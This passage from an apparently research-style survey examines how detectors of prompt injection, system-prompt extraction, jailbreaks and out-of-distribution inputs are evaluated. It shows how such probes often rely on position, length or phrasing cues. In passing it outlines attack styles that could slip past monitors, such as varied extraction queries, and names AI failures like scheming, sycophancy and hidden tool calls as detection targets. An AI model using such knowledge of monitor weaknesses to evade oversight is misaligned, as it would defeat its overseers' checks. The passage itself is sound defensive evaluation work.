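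Another of Fomin's experiments suggests that cleanly removing dataset-specific information may be impossible, because the directions that identify a dataset evidently also help to identify attacks. Deleting the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset lowered held-out accuracy by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. Deleting the identifying directions had much larger effects on individual datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, the set of attacks in tool outputs.

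### Baselines that never see the model

An easier diagnostic is to test how well a simple classifier does with only the suspected surface features. Kale and Vishwanath did this in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (October 2026) for probes meant to detect instructions hidden in what an AI agent reads. They used AgentDojo, which simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel service. The standard evaluation for such probes uses runs in which an attack occurred. It counts moments when the agent has just read the attacker's text as positives and all other moments in the same runs as negatives.

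The baseline uses only seven numbers about each moment in a conversation. Four describe the moment's position, such as the step number, and three are lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. None describes the content of the text. Across six models, the baseline reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 when training and test used the same applications, and 0.91 to 0.96 on applications absent from training. The probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so this test can provide very little evidence that they detect anything beyond position and length.

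A baseline that scores well shows that a test can be passed without detecting the property of interest, but it doesn't show that the probe passes it the same way. In an earlier study of an agent that reads web pages, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*) found that a baseline using four numbers perfectly separated pages with injected text from clean ones (AUROC 1.000). The probes scored 0.705 and 0.771 on the two kinds of text injection, so they can't have been making full use of the same cue. One of the four numbers was the difference in length between a page and its clean version, which a deployed monitor wouldn't have.

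Researchers can also subtract a baseline's score from a probe's score to see what the probe adds, which is much more informative than the probe's raw score. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports that a probe on a Mistral model scored 2.5 percentage points higher than a baseline that used only the length of the response.

### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct way to find a spurious cue is to change the input. Kale and Vishwanath built matched versions of each attack that share the same moment in the same task:

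- The clean twin has no injected text at all.
- The look-alike keeps the attacker's formatting but contains a harmless notice, for instance about a rescheduled meeting.
- The harmless instruction is a plain sentence meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The plain-text attack keeps the attacker's request and drops the formatting.

A monitor should flag only the last of these. They then trained a second probe whose negatives included clean twins and look-alikes and whose positives included plain-text attacks. The table gives the median share flagged across the six models at a threshold of 0.5.

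| Test input | Standard, seen applications | Matched, seen applications | Standard, new applications | Matched, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probe clearly relies heavily on a surface feature, but it also learned something useful about the attacks. It flagged four in five clean twins, where the only thing to detect was a familiar point in the conversation. However, it also ranked real attacks above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for the seven-number baseline.

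Part of the improvement came from a different way of fitting the probe. Changing only the fitting method cut false alarms on clean twins from 80% to 59%, and adding the matched examples cut them to 17%. For look-alikes, almost all of the improvement came from the data. Each kind of negative mainly removed the shortcut it was designed to remove. For example, adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of clean twins.

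No probe trained on harmless instructions, so the fall from 90% to 33% is some evidence that the repair carries over to other harmless text. It carries over less well to other formats. All the training look-alikes used one attack template. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other templates, the repaired probe flagged 49% of them in seen applications, compared with 11% in the template it had trained on. A builder who adds matched negatives therefore has to check whether the detector has already seen the kind used in the test, just as with the outliers.

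The repair lowered recall in new applications, where the repaired probe caught 58% of plain-text attacks and the standard probe caught 95%. But the repaired probe was better at ranking these attacks above their clean twins, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. Its scores were lower overall in unfamiliar applications, so many attacks that it ranked correctly fell below the 0.5 threshold.

When the threshold was reset to flag 1% of each new application's own normal traffic, the repaired probe caught 74% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the standard probe caught 87%. Most clean twins score below such a strict threshold, so most of the effect of the standard probe's shortcut doesn't show up. An operator who can calibrate on local traffic might reasonably prefer the standard probe. At the default threshold, however, the standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million tool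 outputs from familiar applications to a slower second check, compared with 74,000 for the repaired probe.

*False Sense of Security* applies the same idea to malicious prompts. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified 98.6% to 100% of the original prompts correctly, but only 8% to 37% of the innocent versions, labelling the rest malicious. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, a collection that includes "How to kill a Python process".

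The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the innocent versions to remove the phrasing typical of the attack datasets, and the probes' accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%. They conclude that the probes rely on that phrasing and on trigger words. The models contained the information needed to do better, since they classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts correctly when asked directly whether each prompt was safe.

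The false alarms on innocent versions are strong evidence that the probes learned spurious features. The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret, because the researchers paraphrased only harmless prompts. A probe that labelled everything harmless unless it was worded like a training attack would have recovered in the same way. Testing paraphrased harmful requests would have shown whether the probes could still detect an attack in new words. The results are also accuracies at a fixed boundary, so the probes might score an original higher than its innocent version even when they flag both, as Kale and Vishwanath's standard probe usually did.

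A matched test can be faulty. If GPT-4o's edits had left harmful requests in place, or if the task were impossible from the activations, every detector would fail. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) argues that researchers must first show that a control can be passed. In two of the safety benchmarks it examines, the image alone determines the label, so the test can't reveal whether a detector uses the user's request. The paper therefore runs its control on 198 pairs that show the same image with one safe and one unsafe request. A detector that uses only the image scores exactly 0.5 on these pairs, while one that uses the requests can score 1. For clean twins, Kale and Vishwanath's repaired probe serves a similar purpose. Its AUROC of 0.98 in familiar applications shows that the distinction is learnable, so the standard probe's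 false alarms aren't caused by an impossible test.

Builders can also put the pairs into the training data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses datasets of up to a million examples in which every example has a partner with the opposite label. One dataset shows the same content twice, once with a rule it breaks and once with a rule it doesn't, so the content alone doesn't predict the label.

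### Shortcuts that every family shares

So far the held-out test has caught narrow detectors, but it can fail to show that a detector relies on a surface feature if all the outlier families have that feature. The seven-number baseline scored above 0.9 in held-out applications because AgentDojo's attacks there, as in the other applications, come at similar moments and nearly always add text.

Image benchmarks, where the label really is "out-of-distribution", have had the same problem. Many studies used outlier images that came with the code for ODIN, the tuned image detector described earlier. In 2019, *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* reported that every image in two of those sets, one from Tiny ImageNet and the other from LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, had a black frame two pixels wide, apparently by mistake. A detector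 that had only learned to spot black frames in one set would have scored perfectly on the other, even though the test would have looked fair because the photographs came from unrelated sources. When the researchers corrected the images, the results of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector changed more than those of their own method.

The resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet shared a different flaw, artificial noise that *CSI* (2020) traced to a faulty resizing operation. A simple measure of image smoothness, which used no neural network, detected these sets surprisingly well, but it no longer did so after the researchers redid the resizing properly. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) likewise warns that resizing artefacts often make results too optimistic.

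The running example could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the English messages come from a chat log that strips the line break at the end of each message, while the Python, Swahili, typos and legal prose come from files that keep it. A detector of final line breaks would have an AUROC of 1 on every family in the rotation, and its seen-to-held-out gap would be zero. Adding a hundred more families from such files would make the evidence look stronger without improving the detector.

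In the earlier worked example, the final line break is a direction that all the families share. A real signal of unfamiliarity would also be a shared direction, so a rotation over families can't separate the two. To separate them, the tester has to add a final line break to some English messages and remove it from some of the Swahili texts. Neither edit should change a general detector's output much.

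### A detector with no gap

AdvGuard, a detector published in October 2026, is a good hard case because its held-out scores are almost perfect and its signal could be either a surface feature or a general signal. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how it protects system prompts, the hidden instructions a company gives a chatbot. Attackers who want to read those instructions often send many variations of the same request, and AdvGuard looks for such series. It is not an OOD detector, because its label is "extraction attempt".

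AdvGuard first runs each query through an ordinary text classifier, which catches blatant requests. It then turns the query into a vector and links it to the most similar earlier query in the session if the two are similar enough. Linked queries form a cluster. When a cluster has at least 30 queries and its total similarity is unusually high, a small neural network determines whether to block the session, based on the cluster's shape and the strength of its links, without the queries' words as input.

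Nayan and colleagues tested the detector on four published attacks, withholding each in turn. Recall was 99.90% on one attack and 100% on the other three, an average of 99.98%, with no false positives. Nearly every other detector with a leave-one-family-out test shows a visible gap between seen and held-out families. This network's only input is the similarities between queries, so it can't learn the phrases a particular attack tends to use, which could be an advantage.

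The detector could also be picking up repetition. Most of these attacks work by refining or mutating a request, so all four may produce repeated similar queries, just as both sets of images had the black frame. Another of Nayan and colleagues' experiments suggests that repetition accounts for most of the detection. A fixed threshold on a cluster's total similarity, without the neural network, caught 99.91% of the attack queries in three streams of conversation. It also flagged between 29.5% and 68.6% of the benign queries, since people talking about one subject repeat themselves too.

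The complete detector is far better at telling these apart. Its false-positive rate was about 3% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, compared with zero in the held-out test. The rates plausibly differ because only the attacks were new in the held-out test. Its benign prompts came from the same pool as those in training, so it provides little evidence about how often the detector flags unfamiliar harmless behaviour.

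Even WildChat may be too easy. Its conversations average about 12 turns, and those in the other two collections average about 9 and 4. Few of these conversations would form a cluster of 30 similar queries on their own, so the network rarely has to classify a long, repetitive, harmless session.

A decisive test would vary repetition and extraction separately. One half of the test needs harmless sessions with at least 30 closely related queries, such as a user revising the same cover letter all afternoon or a programmer repeatedly asking for small changes. These sessions should match real attacks in the number of queries and in how similar the queries are. In the most demanding version, a developer would repeatedly reword their own system prompt, because then the topic would match too.

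The other half needs attacks that extract the hidden instructions without repeating themselves. An attacker could ask for a translation, then a poem, then a table, recovering a different fragment each time. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that short sessions and queries in very different styles may escape the graph, but add that such tactics would take more queries and make each one less useful. The testers would need to report this half with the ordinary text classifier switched off, since it might catch some attacks by their wording and hide a failure of the graph.

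If AdvGuard blocks the cover letter, it is relying on a spurious feature, and if it misses the varied attacks, it is narrow. If it passes the first half of the test but fails the second, it would detect one style of extraction very reliably, which is still useful to an operator whose attackers use that style. Readers are likely to take the 99.98% figure to mean that AdvGuard detects extraction in general, which would be justified only if it passed both halves.

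## Whether training on more families yields a general detector

A builder whose probe detects only Python can add Swahili, typos and legal prose to its training data, and then a hundred more families. As the list grows, a rule that flags anything unlike the reference data should become easier to learn than a separate rule for every family, and it would also catch families missing from the training data. In the earlier worked example, when all families share a component, training on twelve of them instead of one raises the held-out AUROC from 0.76 to 0.90. If real data behaves the same way, builders only have to collect enough variety, without foreseeing the next kind of unusual input.

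### Outlier exposure

The best-known evidence for this hope comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They start with an ordinary classifier f, which gives an input a probability for each of k classes, and fine-tune it to minimise

average over reference inputs of [ − log f_y(x) ] + λ × average over outliers of [ − (1/k) × sum over c of log f_c(x′) ]

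The first term is smaller when the classifier gives the correct class y a higher probability. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, so minimizing it trains the classifier to be unsure about outliers. With ten classes, the second term is 2.30 if each class gets 10%, and 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each. After fine-tuning, the detector is the maximum softmax probability described earlier.

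For small photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues took the training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and removed any images that also appear in the reference datasets. For text, they used sentences from Wikipedia. They kept these outliers disjoint from the test outliers and chose λ on separate validation outliers. They then ran the same detector on every test set without retuning it. The table gives average AUROCs over the test sets.

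| Reference data | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Photographs of scenes | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Film reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 |

These gains are large, but "disjoint" here means only that the training and test data share no images, and they can still share families. A web scrape of that size surely contains rooms, landscapes and textured surfaces, as do several of the test sets. By the standard set out earlier, those test sets are new datasets from families the detector has probably seen.

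Some of what the classifiers learned from photographs did carry over to very different images. With the ten-class photographs as reference, exposure to web photographs raised the AUROC on random noise whose pixels take only two values from 0.799 to 0.998. For a classifier of house numbers exposed only to natural photographs, the AUROC on emojis rose from 0.964 to 0.998.

### Which outliers to use

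Whether training on outliers helps depends on which outliers are used. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to reference images, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new kinds of outlier. Text outliers worked much better after preprocessing made them look more like the reference text. Without that step, they warn, the network may learn an easy shortcut.

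They also varied the number of classes among the outliers and scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector finds more outliers with fewer false alarms. Ten classes of outlier gave 78.5%, thirty gave 85.1% and fifty gave 85.3%, and adding more classes after that barely helped. That could mean that thirty classes are varied enough to teach a general rule. It could also mean that the extra classes added no new families, since all of them were small photographs of objects from one collection. If so, these scores don't show how much a truly different family would add.

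Outliers close to the reference data seem to be worth more than distant ones. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained classifiers of the hundred-class photographs with three alternative sets of outliers. Two were existing datasets. For the third, they trained an image generator to produce pictures that look like the reference images but belong to none of the classes, which in practice meant jumbled patches of familiar objects. They tested every classifier on Tiny ImageNet, a collection that none had trained on:

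| Outliers in training | AUROC, ResNet-50 | AUROC, Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.795 | 0.818 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Photographs from ten other classes | 0.831 | 0.830 |
| Generated near outliers | 0.844 | 0.856 |

Near outliers helped on house numbers as well as on Tiny ImageNet, where they might be expected to help most because its photographs of objects are fairly close to the reference data. On house numbers, the ResNet-50's AUROC rose from 0.810 to 0.870. But when Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the most difficult outliers, detection of the hardest anomalies improved and detection of plain noise got slightly worse.

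### Where the gains stop

Outlier exposure has done less well on larger problems. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, first confirmed that it nearly solves the standard tests for ten-class photographs, raising the average AUROC from 0.944 to 0.986. They then tested it on ImageNet and on collections of birds, cars and aircraft, where some test images came from unseen classes and others were corrupted or artistic versions of familiar classes.

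| Training | AUROC, altered images of known classes | AUROC, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.773 | 0.841 |
| With scene photographs as outliers | 0.712 | 0.808 |
| With 15 million web photographs as outliers | 0.731 | 0.711 |

The largest and presumably most varied set of outliers hurt performance on unseen classes the most. But on the unseen ImageNet classes alone, the scene photographs slightly raised the AUROC, from 0.803 to 0.824 on the easier half and from 0.751 to 0.756 on the harder half.

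Wang, Vaze and Han think outlier exposure did so well on the small benchmarks largely because its training outliers overlapped with the test outliers. In the network's features, the two sets lay close together on the small benchmarks and further apart on the large ones. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is not conclusive because the image size, the network and the reference data also differed between the small and large benchmarks. A second possible cause is that the training may have taught the classifier to be unsure about its own reference classes, since the fifteen million web photographs probably include many dogs, cars and birds.

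Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure did not help on every test set, even with small images. They trained one network on the ten-class photographs without outliers and another with outliers from 597 classes of object. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the test sets with unseen classes, but not on handwritten digits, which they attribute to how much digits differ from natural photographs. This fits poorly with the successful transfer from photographs to emojis and noise. Training evidently transfers to some distant families and not others, and neither paper offers a way to predict which.

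In the same experiment, outlier exposure made the network over 10% less accurate at classifying altered images of familiar classes. Detection scores don't measure this loss. The network had learned to make low-confidence predictions across a large region of possible images, which includes familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. Classification suffered because the same network classifies images and detects outliers. A probe that reads an assistant's activations doesn't change the assistant, so training the probe on a thousand families could cause false alarms but wouldn't make the assistant's answers worse.

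Li and colleagues also tried giving the classifier an extra class for outliers. The normal classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the outliers were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as outliers but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. The experiment clearly shows what happens when the training outliers lack variety, but two kinds of outlier are too few to count against the idea that more variety would help.

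### When example anomalies do harm

Training on extra outliers might not help a detector, and can even make it worse than training on none. The gap between seen and held-out shifts can't show this, because it compares two detectors that were both trained on outliers. Checking for this harm requires a comparison with a detector trained only on reference data.

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, made that comparison for six detectors on three datasets, holding the false-positive rate fixed. In one experiment, the normal data were pictures of tops, and the labelled anomalies were shirts, which look much like tops. Recall rose on shirts and similar clothes such as pullovers, but stayed the same or fell considerably on dissimilar items such as boots. With data on radio spectrum misuse, recall on the training anomaly and a close variant rose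 from almost zero to over 93%, while recall on two other types dropped by more than 50%.

When the labelled anomalies were trainers, which look nothing like tops, recall rose to at least 0.8 on trainers, sandals, boots and bags and hardly changed on the other classes. Ye and colleagues suggest that training on anomalies close to the normal data changes the detector's scores more across all inputs, so it also does more harm to the detection of other anomalies.

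The outliers in this experiment were less varied than those in the earlier one, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the finding that near outliers are best. Shirts are one class on one side of the normal data, so a detector can learn to separate them by moving its boundary there and relaxing it elsewhere. The generated outliers in the earlier experiment surrounded a hundred classes. Anyone who trains a detector on near outliers should probably make sure that they differ from the reference data in many ways.

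Even training on a mixture of classes can lower recall on another class. Ye and colleagues trained on shirts and trainers together, in three different proportions. Recall rose on most of the other classes, but in all three cases it fell on trousers, which resemble neither. That drop would be hard to notice in an average across classes.

An experiment with coloured digits shows how much the coverage of the training outliers matters. Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, defined the normal data as all red digits plus the digit one in any colour, so a green seven was an anomaly. A classifier trained with handwritten letters in seven colours as outliers reached an AUROC of 0.98. The same kind of classifier reached 0.75 when it was trained on real anomalies that were all blue. The test anomalies came in six colours, including blue. If the colours were equally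 common and the classifier ranked the blue anomalies almost perfectly, its AUROC on the other five colours was only about 0.70.

Although the letters weren't digits, they made better training data than genuine anomalies of a single colour. This supports training on varied data, but it is weaker evidence about unseen families than it seems, because the letters came in every colour that the test used. A fair test of generality would leave one colour out of the letters as well.

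### Variety or resemblance

When a detector trained on six families catches a seventh, the variety of the six may have taught it something general, or one of them may resemble the seventh. Feng and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations, using the seven withheld failures in MOOD. The detectors are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label conversations safe or unsafe, so again they don't label anything "out-of-distribution".

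For each held-out failure, they compare two arrangements:

- In the union, six guard models each train on the main training set plus one of the other failures. A conversation counts as caught if any of the six flags it.
- In the all-but-one arrangement, a single guard model trains on the main set plus all six other failures.

If hidden tool calls resemble missing tools, both arrangements benefit. Only the second lets a model learn from several failures at once, so a higher score there points to a gain from the combination. (It doesn't isolate variety completely, because the single model also sees more failures in total. With scheming held out, it gets 9,229 extra conversations, and no model in the union gets more than 2,203.)

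The table shows recall for the smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters. It omits "controlling", which was only partly held out.

| Held-out failure | No failures added | Best single addition | Union of six models | All six in one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 14.4% | 33.4% | 36.1% | 70.2% |
| Hidden tool calls | 0.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 22.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 27.4% | 38.6% | 46.3% | 44.1% |
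| Extreme sycophancy | 35.8% | 47.2% | 49.7% | 42.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.1% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.0% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Training on the combined failures nearly doubled recall on scheming and tripled it on hidden tool calls, but on other failures it had no effect or made detection worse. A 9-billion-parameter model also showed large gains on those two failures and little difference on most of the others. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone. That seems right, though their comparison is somewhat biased against varied data.

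The reason is the false-positive rate. Each of the six models in the union has its own threshold, set to flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they may flag anything from 1% to 6%. The combined model flags only 1%. In the earlier worked example, with six training families, the union of six single-family probes catches 37% of a new family and flags 5.4% of reference inputs. A probe trained on all six families catches 24% at a 1% false-positive rate, but would catch 51% at 5.4%. The combined model's small deficit on jailbreaks could easily hide a similar gain. The combined model is 5.5 points ahead of the best single addition, which has the same false-positive rate.

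The losses on missing tools and sycophancy are harder to dismiss, because there the combined model also does worse than a model trained with a single addition. The likely cause is dilution. Only one other failure, hidden tool calls, helps with missing tools, and mixing in five unrelated failures probably makes the model rely less on what those two have in common. The worked example shows the same effect. If the new family's mark has a cosine of 0.5 with the mark of one training family, a probe trained on that family alone catches 57% of the new family at 1% false positives, while a probe trained on that family and five others catches 39%. If the new family has no such relative, going from one training family to six raises recall from 9% to 24%.

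Scheming fits the second pattern. Each of the six additions raised recall on its own, from 14.4% to at least 21.7%, perhaps because each contained some of the same signal. None of the additions helped with insecure code. The conversation around the code may look ordinary, and recognising the harm requires spotting security holes, which a detector can't learn from the other failures.

Hidden tool calls fit this pattern less well. Missing tools was the only single family that helped detect them, yet training on the combination did far better. Perhaps a model must learn what both tool calls and secretly harmful behaviour look like to catch them, and only the combined model learns both.

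The tool-use results could also be explained by the guard model learning that tool calls are unsafe. The added sets contain only failures, so this could happen if the main training data has few harmless tool calls. The model would then catch more of the other tool-use set without having learned anything about deception. The safe conversations used to set the threshold are ordinary chats, so they wouldn't reveal this. Testing for it would require harmless tool-use conversations as matched negatives.

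### Changing the detector instead of the data

If a detector's training data already contains many sources, a better training method might use them more effectively. Domain generalisation is the study of such methods, which use a record of each example's source. They typically penalise features that behave differently across sources, or give extra weight to the source on which the classifier does worst. Fomin tried seven of these methods on the malicious-prompt data, and none closed the gap between performance in cross-validation and performance on withheld datasets.

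The data may be part of the problem. Most of those datasets have only one label, so a method that suppresses features of the source also suppresses features that predict the label. More fundamentally, no training method can strengthen a shared component if the training families don't have one.

Changing the architecture can help when the cause of failure is known and specific. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probe designs for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks performed poorly when inputs went from short to very long. The averaging problem mentioned earlier explains much of the difficulty, and training on more examples of attacks in short messages would not fix it. If 50 suspicious tokens each score 4 and harmless tokens score 0 on average, the mean score is 2 for a message of 100 tokens but 0.002 for one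 of 100,000.

Keeping the highest token score avoids the dilution, but in a long text the highest harmless score can exceed the suspicious ones. If harmless scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 100 is typically around 2.5, but the highest of 100,000 is around 4.4, above the suspicious tokens' score of 4. Averaging over a sliding window of 50 tokens and keeping the highest average works better. The suspicious passage still scores 4, while the highest harmless window reaches only about 0.6, provided the token scores vary independently. One of Kramár and colleagues' new designs is of this type.

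These designs address length, one kind of shift, which the builders knew about beforehand. The probes also had to handle multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe needs varied training data as well as the right architecture to generalise broadly across such shifts.

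## Whether there is a general out-of-distribution property to detect

Training on more families can produce a general detector only if the families share something, like the common direction u that the worked example assumed. Python, Swahili, typos and legal prose are grouped together only because they all differ from the English conversation that the builder chose as the reference, and they may have nothing else in common.

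The obvious candidate for a shared property is improbability, since the reference source would rarely or never produce an OOD input. Improbability distinguishes Swahili well but typos less well, because people who chat in English make typos all the time, and a message with three typos could have come from either source.

Improbability also depends on how the inputs are described, because a probability density changes when the coordinates change, as Li and colleagues point out. Suppose a quantity u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that no value is more unusual than any other. If a builder records v = u² instead, the density of v is 1/(2√v). The input with u = 0.1 now has a density of 5 and the input with u = 1 has a density of 0.5, so the second looks ten times less typical, although the inputs are the same. The Mahalanobis distance is unaffected by stretching and rotation, but not by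 a nonlinear change such as this one. The ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) stays the same under any change of coordinates, but computing it requires knowing what the OOD inputs are like.

### No score works against every source

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that every detector does no better than guessing against some OOD source. A detector reduces each input to one score, and many different inputs get the same score. A new source can therefore produce different inputs from the in-distribution data but produce each score exactly as often. At any threshold, the detector then flags the same share of inputs from both.

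For example, suppose half the messages in the English reference data have an even number of words, and the monitor's score is unrelated to word count. A new source sends the same kind of messages, but only those with an even number of words. These messages are OOD by definition because they come from a different source, but the monitor's AUROC is 0.5.

The proof makes few assumptions about the detector, which can even use the true reference distribution. It assumes that the detector gives some different inputs the same score, as any practical detector does, and that it evaluates one input at a time. The second assumption matters because a tester with a thousand messages from the new source would notice that none had an odd number of words.

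The most important assumption is that the OOD source can be anything. A detector that counts words would do better on the source whose messages all have an even number of words, with an AUROC of 0.75. No detector could do better than that or exceed 2% recall at 1% false positives, because each of these messages is only twice as common in the new source as in the reference. But no operator would want an alarm for messages with an even number of words. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers must specify which OOD sources matter before comparing detectors, since a detector that gains power against one source loses it against another.

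### Why ruling out overlap is not enough

One natural restriction is to count a source as out-of-distribution (OOD) only if it never produces anything the reference distribution could produce. Zhang and colleagues think most pairs of image datasets meet this condition, since nobody would expect to find a house number among photographs of animals and vehicles, however many samples they drew. If the distributions don't overlap, a perfect model of the reference distribution would be a perfect detector, because it would give every OOD input a probability of zero.

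Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe a density model trained on pictures of clothing that gives handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. They attribute such failures to the model learning mostly how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, little of which is specific to clothing. Zhang and colleagues also attribute this kind of failure to estimation error.

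More reference data doesn't necessarily remove the error. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask when a learner that sees only reference examples can get close to the best possible detector with high probability. They derive a necessary condition for this and prove that it is impossible in several settings. They note that some of the assumptions behind these theorems may not hold in practice, and they identify practical settings where detection is learnable. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) repeat that caveat in a later version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

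In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extend the negative result and then look for ways around it. They show that guaranteeing no overlap between in-distribution and OOD data is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the learner can use any detector and any number of examples.

For example, a learner might see 1,000 reference inputs, each a single number between 0 and 1. The reference distribution might cover the whole interval, or it might consist of a billion separate points, with OOD values filling the gaps between them. The samples would look the same in both cases. A detector that accepts values between those points would miss every OOD value in the second case, and a detector that flags them would flag nearly all the reference data in the first.

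The learner needs more information about how reference and OOD inputs differ. The table gives some of Garov and Chaudhuri's results. "Learnable" means that the detector can reach any target accuracy given enough examples, though the number needed may depend on the unknown distributions. A fixed sample size is a stronger guarantee because the same number of examples is enough in every case.

| What the learner knows in advance | Learnable? | With a fixed sample size? |
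|---|---|---|
| Reference and OOD inputs never overlap | No | No |
| A minimum distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the reference data lie in a region of limited size |
| They never overlap, and one of them has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| They never overlap, and the reference has a density on a region without holes or dents | Yes | No |

When the distance τ is known, the detector accepts an input if it lies within τ of some reference example and flags everything else. It never misses an OOD input, because none can be that close to a reference example. At first it also flags many reference inputs, but it flags fewer as new examples fill in the space.

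Covering the space can take an impossible number of examples. Suppose the reference inputs are spread evenly through a ball whose diameter is ten times τ. In d dimensions, each example covers at most (1/5)^d of the ball. That is 4% in two dimensions, but in 100 dimensions it would take about 10^70 examples to cover the ball. This is a worst case, because real activations occupy much less of their space, but it shows that "learnable" doesn't mean learnable from the data a builder has.

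In the running example, a gap between English and Swahili is plausible. There is probably no gap between clean English and English with typos, since genuine messages contain anywhere from no typos to dozens. No amount of reference data would let a detector identify the typo family perfectly.

### Features learned for another purpose

The theorems concern what could go wrong in principle, but Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors fail in practice because they measure something other than whether an input comes from a different source. Most use a network trained to classify reference inputs. Detectors based on activations measure whether an input's features are far from familiar ones, and detectors based on confidence measure whether the network's classification is uncertain. An input can be OOD without having unfamiliar features or an uncertain classification.

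In one demonstration, a network trained to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks receives pictures of dogs. People can easily tell dogs from all three classes, but the network's training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. The Mahalanobis distance on its features detects the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

Li and colleagues studied how often the necessary information is missing, using four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For each of three OOD datasets, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate reference features from OOD features, and tested it on new examples from the same two sources. This test on a seen shift estimates the best score any detector could reach. The oracle could not cleanly separate the hardest dataset, ImageNet-OOD, from the reference data. Even with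 a much larger network trained on internet images, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points below perfect.

The oracle is linear, so a more flexible classifier using those features might separate inputs that the oracle can't. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the shortfall irreducible for any detector that uses those features. Still, a detector with no OOD examples is unlikely to do better than the oracle.

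The experiment with principal components, mentioned earlier, shows a different problem. The features contain the information, but the detector can't select the relevant ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the 32 directions of greatest variance in the combined ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD features, the Mahalanobis distance got better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images but worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals. For two of the four networks, the irrelevant directions explained nearly all of the distance's avoidable error.

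These results are strong evidence that no single small set of directions reveals every kind of OOD image. They are weaker evidence against other kinds of general signal, because the distance computed from all the features still detects many of these images, though less well than a distance tailored to each dataset.

Confidence is also an unreliable sign of whether an input is out of distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could correctly receive more than one label, so the network has low confidence in them even though they are normal inputs. Confidence-based detectors separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In text, Li and colleagues tested a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, with 96.3% accuracy on its reference data. At a threshold that accepted 95% of reference inputs, the confidence-based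 detectors also accepted more than 92% of the inputs from each of two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, poses the same task with different sentences, so the classifier may have had good reason to be confident, but the detectors still missed the change of source.

### What real shifts have in common

The sceptical argument shows that general detection is impossible without assumptions about the OOD inputs, but such assumptions may still be realistic. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real datasets have helpful properties, such as a clear gap between reference and OOD inputs. Users don't select their messages to match the score distribution of an assistant's monitor, except perhaps for attackers who know the monitor.

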